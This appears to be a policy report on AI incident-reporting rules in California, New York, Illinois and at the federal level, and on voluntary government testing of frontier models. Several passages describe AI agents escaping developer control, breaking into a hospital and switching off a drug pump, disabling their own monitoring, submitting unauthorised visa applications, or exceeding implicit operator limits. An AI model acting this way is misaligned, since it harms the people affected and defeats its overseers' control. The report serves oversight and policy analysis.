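The other is the transparency report, which a developer must publish no later than the model. A smaller frontier developer has to provide little more than basic product details: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also include its risk summaries and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

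Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They do not have to send the full text to the state, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

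### Who else sees the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from public-records law. The Attorney General and Cal OES may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. The list does not include foreign authorities, so if a developer reported an incident that had hurt people in Europe, Cal OES would have no explicit route under SB 53 for telling the EU's AI Office.

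From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, points out that the public will not learn which models were involved. The report may also have to be vague about what happened, because the law covers so few companies that people in the industry could guess which one was involved from a detailed account of an incident.

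### The penalty

Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for violations, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to report an incident, failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement that the law forbids, and not following the company's own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is 600 times as high.

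SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, which could matter more than the maximum penalty. A company that missed four quarterly summaries would presumably have committed four violations. The count is less clear for a company that neglected one promise in its framework for a year.

### When a federal rule can stand in

SB 53 lets companies replace California's incident reporting with a federal equivalent. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to address catastrophic risk if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose to follow it.

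The federal standard does not have to provide for any reports to California, so the state could lose its own source of information. But the substitution applies only to incident reporting, so developers would still have to produce the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

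### The first year

Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure portal linked from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The portal accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries.

California has not published a count of the reports it has received. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state register California Agency Reports, lists the first yearly report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows nothing filed so far. A low count would be hard to interpret because developers mostly have to report incidents only after harm has happened, so there may be few reports even in a year with many near misses.

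California said the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original, tougher bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

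Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. By early October he had subpoenaed the company for more details about the security and risks of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). OpenAI would not have had to include those details in a four-item incident report, even if it had been required to file one. On 16 November Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

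A report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, discusses the problems of putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose what lies behind it, and government bodies check their claims. They identify three early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years:

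- which companies the law should cover
- how detailed the safety frameworks should be
- how officials should triage information about incidents

The California Department of Technology is collecting public input on the first of these. Triage could be hard because anyone can file a report through the portal, and a report may be only a paragraph long. Cal OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. Singer and colleagues also say that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them now works at Cal OES, and another at Anthropic.

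SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text supports this objection, since it provides for no inspections, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen the network of organizations that evaluate models.

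California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In September, he also ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

On 18 November the state published recommendations that go much further, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, California would expand incident reporting, set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. As of 6 December 2026, developers do not have to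 follow these proposals.

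## What will New York and Illinois require from January 2027?

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York and Illinois, compared with 15 days in California. Both states use California's definition of such an incident, so their officials will hear about the same few events sooner. New York has created an office that can use regulations to ask for more information, and Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028.

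### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. New York governors often make such bargains instead of vetoing a bill, and this one followed heavy lobbying by technology companies, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53.

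The rewrite dropped several parts of the 2025 bill:

- a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- a duty to send safety protocols to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division
- a duty to report some events that had hurt nobody, such as a theft of model weights, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm
- fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (the limits are now $1 million and $3 million)

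The third change will have the most effect on what New York learns. The 2025 bill might have required a developer to report that a spy agency had copied its weights, but the final law, like California's, doesn't require a report until somebody is injured.

The law became broader in other respects. The 2025 bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, while the final law requires every frontier developer to report incidents. It also added the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

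The law that takes effect in January does not require audits, but many summaries still describe earlier versions of the act. For example, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, October 2026) lists regular audits among the act's requirements and links to a draft even older than the one the legislature passed.

### The 72-hour clock

A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by postponing its conclusion, because learning the facts can start the 72-hour period.

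Because the act uses "or" without specifying that the earlier moment counts, a developer could have the facts for weeks, report within 72 hours of its formal determination, and claim to have met the deadline. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would make the words about reasonable belief almost pointless. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, gets into a hospital's computers and switches off a drug pump, which injures a patient. At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, the hospital sends the developer logs that point clearly to its model. The developer's engineers spend a week checking the logs and confirm on 8 February that their model was responsible.

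| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report due in this case | 16 February, or 23 February if "discovery" means confirmation | 10 a.m. on 4 February | 10 a.m. on 4 February |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

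New York and Illinois would get their reports four days before the engineers finished checking, so the reports might be incomplete or partly wrong. The developer may correct them later, but neither state requires it to.

All three states also have the 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets New York's version as requiring a report to the office even if the developer has already told the police. The act itself is not much clearer on this than California's law.

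### Models that somebody else has modified

A developer that lets others download its model may know little about what they do to it. In her December 2025 memorandum, Hochul wrote that a report on a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final act has no such clause.

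The omission probably makes little difference to what a developer may write. New York requires the same four brief items as California, and the developer can add that it does not know how the third party changed the model. But that uncertainty does not extend the deadline once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If the state sues, a large developer may argue that someone else is responsible for the harm.

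The act also doesn't define when a heavily modified model stops being one of the developer's own frontier models. A company that had released its model's weights could argue that it didn't have to report an incident involving a version others had heavily modified.

### New York's new office

Reports in New York go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul proposed it as a "central, authoritative body" for digital safety, according to the National Law Review. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, a regulator that has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

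DIGIT can make rules "as needed" to implement the act, a broad power that Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts with California's law. It may also consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as by sending DIGIT their safety frameworks or further information after an incident.

This power could eventually affect the developer whose unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon. Under the act alone, as in California, that developer has no incident to report, but DIGIT could try to issue a regulation requiring developers to report test results that show such a capability. The developer might object that the legislature had already decided which events developers must report, though the act's list of possible additions is explicitly open-ended.

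New York's law differs from California's in some less visible ways too:

- A large developer can replace the three-monthly summaries of internal risk with another schedule only if DIGIT agrees. In California the developer chooses.
- DIGIT may pass both incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other "governmental entities". The act does not limit these to American ones, so DIGIT could arguably send a report to the EU's AI Office.
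- A developer that follows a federal reporting standard instead must send New York copies of its federal reports at the same time.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement every two years, naming its main owners and three contacts for officials, and pay a share of the office's costs.
- The act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for the million-dollar penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for a missing or false disclosure statement. A year without a statement would cost $365,000, which is less than seven hours of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, the minimum to count as large. The Attorney General could seek a larger penalty for the same failure.

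In autumn 2026, New York was still setting up this system. In September, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). These steps do not add to what developers must report about an incident.

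In a memo on how the state could improve its reporting, Matias and Zhang argue that a compute threshold misses much of the danger from AI agents, and that the state should also consider a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If such models fall below the threshold, nobody has to report what they do.

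They also want reporting duties to extend to the companies that deploy models, because the developer of a downloadable model often cannot see how it behaves in use. DIGIT might struggle to require this by regulation, since the act places its duties on frontier developers. But it must accept incident reports from the public, so a hospital or software company could report voluntarily. They also suggest making these reports easy to file, which would probably need no change in the law.

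### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same companies as the other two laws. A developer must send its incident report both to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with less powerful models.

Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and also apply only to large developers. Like New York, Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay to administer the law, but Illinois requires the statement every year. Like California, it protects safety staff who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. It also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier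 models.

In California and New York, a designated federal standard can substitute only for the state's incident reporting requirements. In Illinois it can substitute for the whole act, provided it includes equivalent outside audits.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies.

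The auditor examines whether the developer has followed Section 10 of the act, which covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and public statements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It writes a report on any material departures from the rules and on the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

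Auditing partly answers the objection that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Suppose a developer's staff conclude in an assessment that an internal model could disable its own monitoring, and the company omits this from its next summary. State officials would be unlikely to notice, but an auditor could find the omission by comparing the summary with the assessment.

The auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident, because incident reporting is in Section 15. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company or charge a fee that depends on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, who might want to be hired again next year. Officials can ask for the audit report, but the company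 is allowed to redact it.

The Illinois duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts in 2028. The delay makes little practical difference, since large developers already need a framework in California and will need one in New York from January 2027.

### Is it useful to have three overlapping laws?

After the hospital incident, the developer would have to file with four authorities in three states. Wiley describes New York's law as "another unique state standard", at odds with the Trump administration's wish for a single national standard. Hayden (2026) writes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration has cited the danger of state laws such as the RAISE Act in defending its own framework.

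The extra incident-reporting burden looks modest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template". A developer could write one report to meet the shortest deadline and send it to all three states. The burden would grow if the states interpreted the same wording differently, for instance on when a model's deception shows "materially increased" risk, or if DIGIT added its own requirements.

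Hochul presented the RAISE Act as part of "a unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Danny Tobey, a lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, thinks the two laws may become a de facto federal standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* defends state laws differently, describing the states as laboratories for a variety of approaches. That argument fits the Illinois audits well, because other states can see whether the audits work before copying them. It is weaker for incident reporting, because all three states use the same definition and would miss the same events.

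Overlap between the state laws helps more with enforcement. If California's Attorney General decided not to pursue a developer that had hidden an incident, New York's or Illinois's still could. If all three sued over a first offense, the developer could owe $3 million instead of $1 million.

The states could also get more from the reports by sharing them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. New York's broad sharing clause would allow DIGIT to send a report to California. California's and Illinois's clauses do not mention other states, so New York might receive no reports in return.

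In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into a federal framework, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January 2027, but a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override the reporting rules of all three states.

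## Is there a federal reporting duty in the United States?

No federal law requires frontier developers as a group to tell the government what they learn about the dangers of their models. A presidential order required this for less than 15 months, until January 2025. In October 2026, a White House task force demanded that AI companies report incidents immediately, but it cited no law requiring them to. Older laws on cybersecurity and personal data apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses. These laws mostly require companies that have been hacked to report it, and none requires developers to report worrying test results.

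### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number that California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A developer had to report:

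- its training activities and plans, and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior, and what the company had done about them

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and obtain information from companies. Anyone who willfully withholds information the government seeks under the act can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics argued that a law meant for steel and munitions did not cover software tests, and the order ended before a court ruled on the question.

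The developer whose model could help make a chemical weapon would probably have had to tell the Commerce Department, even though the model was unreleased and nobody had been hurt. This is uncertain because the order tied the test results to guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, had not yet written, and until then it listed biological weapons by name but not chemical ones.

Commerce began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports that September, but it never finalized the regulation. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No model was publicly known to have passed the threshold by then, so Commerce had probably received more plans than test results. A later president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, but that president's successor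 could revoke it just as quickly.

### Laws written for other purposes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe what happened, when, and how far it reached, and estimate the financial effect, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The SEC does not allow companies to unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident is material. A company that finds an intruder on Monday 1 March 2027 and decides on Friday 12 March that the intrusion is material has until Thursday 18 March to disclose it.

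An incident can be dangerous without mattering to investors. The theft of a company's best model would probably be material, but an agent that spent a week outside its test environment might cost shareholders nothing. The rule also concerns incidents that threaten the company's own systems or data, so a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's computers may have nothing to disclose. The rule does not apply to private companies.

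All 50 states require companies to notify people, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Federal statutes add similar duties in fields such as healthcare and finance. Model weights are not personal information under these laws, so they do not require notice when only weights are stolen.

A third law could bring more reports to the federal government, but its reporting requirements are not yet in effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA missed its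 October 2025 deadline. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule's final scope will determine whether an AI developer counts as critical infrastructure, and many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope.

For three kinds of event, the duties would fall as follows:

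| Event | SEC rule | Data-breach laws | CIRCIA, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model weights | The developer, if it is a public company and the theft is material | Nobody, unless the thief also takes personal data | The developer, if the final rule covers it |
| A developer's agent breaks into a hospital and copies patient records | The hospital's owner, if it is a public company and the breach is material | The hospital | The hospital, if the final rule covers it |
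| A test shows that a model could help make a chemical weapon | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In the second row, the hospital must report even though it may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer, whose logs could show exactly what the agent did, generally has no duty under these laws.

Government contracts can add another duty. Defense contractors must generally report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects sensitive military information on their systems. This rule would apply to an AI developer holding such information, but it again concerns attacks on the contractor, so it would not normally cover what the contractor's model did to others.

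### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force named after his administration's preferred term for AI. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor.

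The task force took its first action on 9 October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications. In a statement to the news site Axios, the task force told all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

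A federal demand binds a private company when it rests on a statute, an agency rule made under a statute, or a contract. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Aydogan reported that its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The 2023 order asked for more, but it at least identified the law it relied on. A company would not break any federal law merely by ignoring the October demand.

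A developer that refused to report would still be taking a risk, because the officials making the demand have other powers. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Export controls can require a company to get a license before it sends technology abroad. The Commerce Department has tried applying them to model weights before, in a rule it announced in January 2025 and dropped that May, before companies had to comply. For a developer with customers around the world, new controls could cost far more than the $1 million California can demand for an unreported incident. But they would be a way of pressuring the company, and the government would have to justify them under export law, where failure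 to send a report would be a weak justification on its own.

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has a more direct tool. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to file a report or answer specific questions, and the order is legally enforceable. In September 2025 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, xAI and others about companion chatbots. A similar order about agents escaping from tests would turn part of the task force's demand into a legal duty for the companies that received it. The order would have to fit the FTC's mission of protecting consumers and competition, and an escape that hurt nobody doesn't easily fit that mission.

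*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the administration's broader preference for lawsuits over new rules and reports experts' doubts that existing US law covers agents that act on their own. Liability might make developers more careful, but it can also make them less willing to disclose what went wrong, since their reports could be used as evidence against them.

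### From a warning to an incentive

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account that Stan cites.

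Michael's job is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. Most of these would not be critical safety incidents under the state laws, which usually require an injury. If companies used the system as intended, the federal government could learn about a stolen model months before California was entitled to a report.

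In November the task force changed its approach and advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. At a meeting, officials told the agencies that their existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Michael also discussed his ongoing work with AI companies on standard reporting protocols. These details need some caution because Emergent is a software company with a news page, and it dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November, a Saturday.

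Advice of this kind can't fully protect a developer that reports an incident. Suppose a developer tells Michael's office that one of its agents got into a power company's network. A federal agency that follows the advice would go easy on the developer, but agencies don't have to follow it, and some may take months to change their policies. California's Attorney General could still investigate, and the power company could still sue. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show exactly what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. Only Congress could protect companies from all of them, for example by barring the use of such reports in court.

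The November advice also weakens the claim that companies were already required to report. Emergent describes the aim of the advice as encouraging voluntary disclosure, although the task force had said five weeks earlier that disclosure was mandatory.

### The October guidance

On 16 October, a week after the task force's statement, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten key practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The agencies wrote them for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but some may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

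A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions it was not instructed to take, and those actions compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits can be "explicit or implicit". For example, an agent told to book a flight would cross an implicit limit if it canceled a colleague's trip to free up a seat, even if the operator had never forbidden this. NIST, NSA and CISA also mention incidents that need not involve hacking, such as agents moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

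A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, if an agent prepares an unauthorized payment of $50,000, it is a near miss if the bank rejects the payment because a second signature is missing, but a control incident if the money goes out, even if the bank returns it the next morning.

Neither definition requires harm, but the state laws mostly do. The widest of these American definitions is therefore in the voluntary document.

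The NSA's press release could make the definition of a control incident seem narrower than it is. The release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), while the guidance includes actions that never affect an outside party. A company that had read only the release might not report an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside the developer's network. The guidance also leaves some room for judgment, because it sets no numerical threshold for "significant". It asks each company to set its own severity criteria and lists severity scores as an area for future work.

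Hoefer explains that companies can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies through channels the guidance provides. They should also preserve the evidence, keep logs that the agent cannot tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A company that did this could send officials a much fuller account than the short statement California requires. The guidance also asks developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them, which matters when a victim notices an incident before the developer does.

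A company can only report incidents it detects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments during the summer of 2026. The president of METR told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. In their guidance, federal agencies warn against relying on AI alone for this monitoring, and recommend independent auditors and more involvement by senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

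The NSA says the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices, but they attached no penalty for declining. The guidance could become binding on a developer if California designated it as a substitute for the state's incident reporting and the developer opted into it.

More federal guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, and listed further work on sharing incident information and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. That division is also unsettled in the state laws, which put their duties on the developer alone.

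### Bills in Congress

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a general duty to report safety findings. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 25 June 2026. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would forward the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

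Unlike the state laws, the bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. The developer with the chemical-weapon result would probably have to report it within a week, even if it never released the model. Commerce would decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It could include models trained with less than 10^26 operations, which the state laws leave out. It could also set the thresholds so high that few findings qualified. PYMNTS reports that the consultation is meant to spare the industry unnecessary burdens.

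The bill's seven-day deadline is a compromise between California's 15 days and New York's three. A few days' delay in reporting a test result would rarely matter, because the danger usually begins when the model is released or stolen. But a week is a long time to wait for a report that an agent is out of control on other people's computers. The October statement asked for immediate disclosure of incidents, which is faster than the bill requires.

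Senators have considered a different approach, a "duty of care", which would require AI companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. Under one proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could ask them for evidence, according to Merken and Scarcella. This power would resemble the EU AI Office's power to request information. It would work well for asking how a company tests its models or guards their weights, but officials might not know to ask about an incident that nobody had reported to them. The two approaches would work better together, because officials could use companies' reports to decide where to direct their questions.

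As of 6 December 2026, neither approach is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Can Washington set aside the state laws?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. It has come close to restricting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar provision to that year's defense bill also failed.

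Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. It also required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but a federal regulation can if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The FCC's powers concern communications by wire and radio, so a standard for AI models would face an obvious legal challenge.

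The FRONTIER Act, the pending bill that would override the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, avoids that problem because Congress itself would be acting. If the Act replaced those rules with a federal duty to report test results and near misses, officials would receive far more information than the three states will under their own rules. A weaker duty could leave governments without California's summaries of risk from unreleased models, which no federal agency now has a right to see.

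Until Congress passes such a law or a court blocks the state laws, companies have to comply with them. SB 53 remains in force, and reporting an incident to Michael's office does not count as reporting it to California.

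## What do governments learn from voluntary testing agreements?

The United States and the United Kingdom test some of the most capable models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. The testers can find dangers that officials would not have learned about through any reporting law, and occasionally some that the developer had missed. But each developer decides whether to take part and what to show the testers, and neither government can use the agreements to stop a release.

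### How a test before release works

The American tester is CAISI, an office within the standards agency NIST. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, is part of the government's science and technology department. Neither is a regulator, so they cannot fine a company or demand its files.

Companies choose which models to offer for testing, so a model that only a company's own staff use may never reach the testers. Testers usually access a model over a network while its weights stay on the company's computers. CAISI looks mainly at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* also lists autonomous capabilities, meaning what a model can do without supervision. UK AISI covers similar subjects and also tests how well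 a model's safeguards hold up.

How much testers learn depends on which version of a model they get. A finished chatbot normally refuses to discuss nerve agents, so testing it shows how well the refusals work, but not what the model could reveal without them. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given government testers versions with some or all safeguards removed. When UK AISI examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI also shared material that no incident report would contain: unreleased prototypes of those protections, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse.

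No American law requires the developer with the chemical-weapon result to report it. But if that developer gives CAISI a version of the model without safeguards, officials will probably discover the capability themselves before the public can use the model.

Governments may understand a model's capabilities better than the company that developed it does. A model's instructions for making a weapon might contain an error that makes them useless, and some of the knowledge needed to spot the error is secret. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defense and secure computing environments among the government resources that no private company can replicate.

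After a test, the testers tell the company what they found, and the company can fix any problems. In the United States, other agencies may also learn of the findings, since an interagency task force is involved in the work, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The official announcements of the US agreements promise access to models but don't mention any duty to hand over the company's own test results, risk assessments or incident logs.

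Testers also cannot delay a launch. Suppose they find an easy way around a model's safeguards three days before its planned release. They can warn the company and ask for more time, but the company can still launch on schedule. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and, in serious cases, keep it off the market.

### From promises to agreements

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised the Biden White House to have outsiders test their models before release and to share information about risks with governments. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models. The promises had little effect at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before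 release.

The first US agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced the memorandums but did not publish their text.

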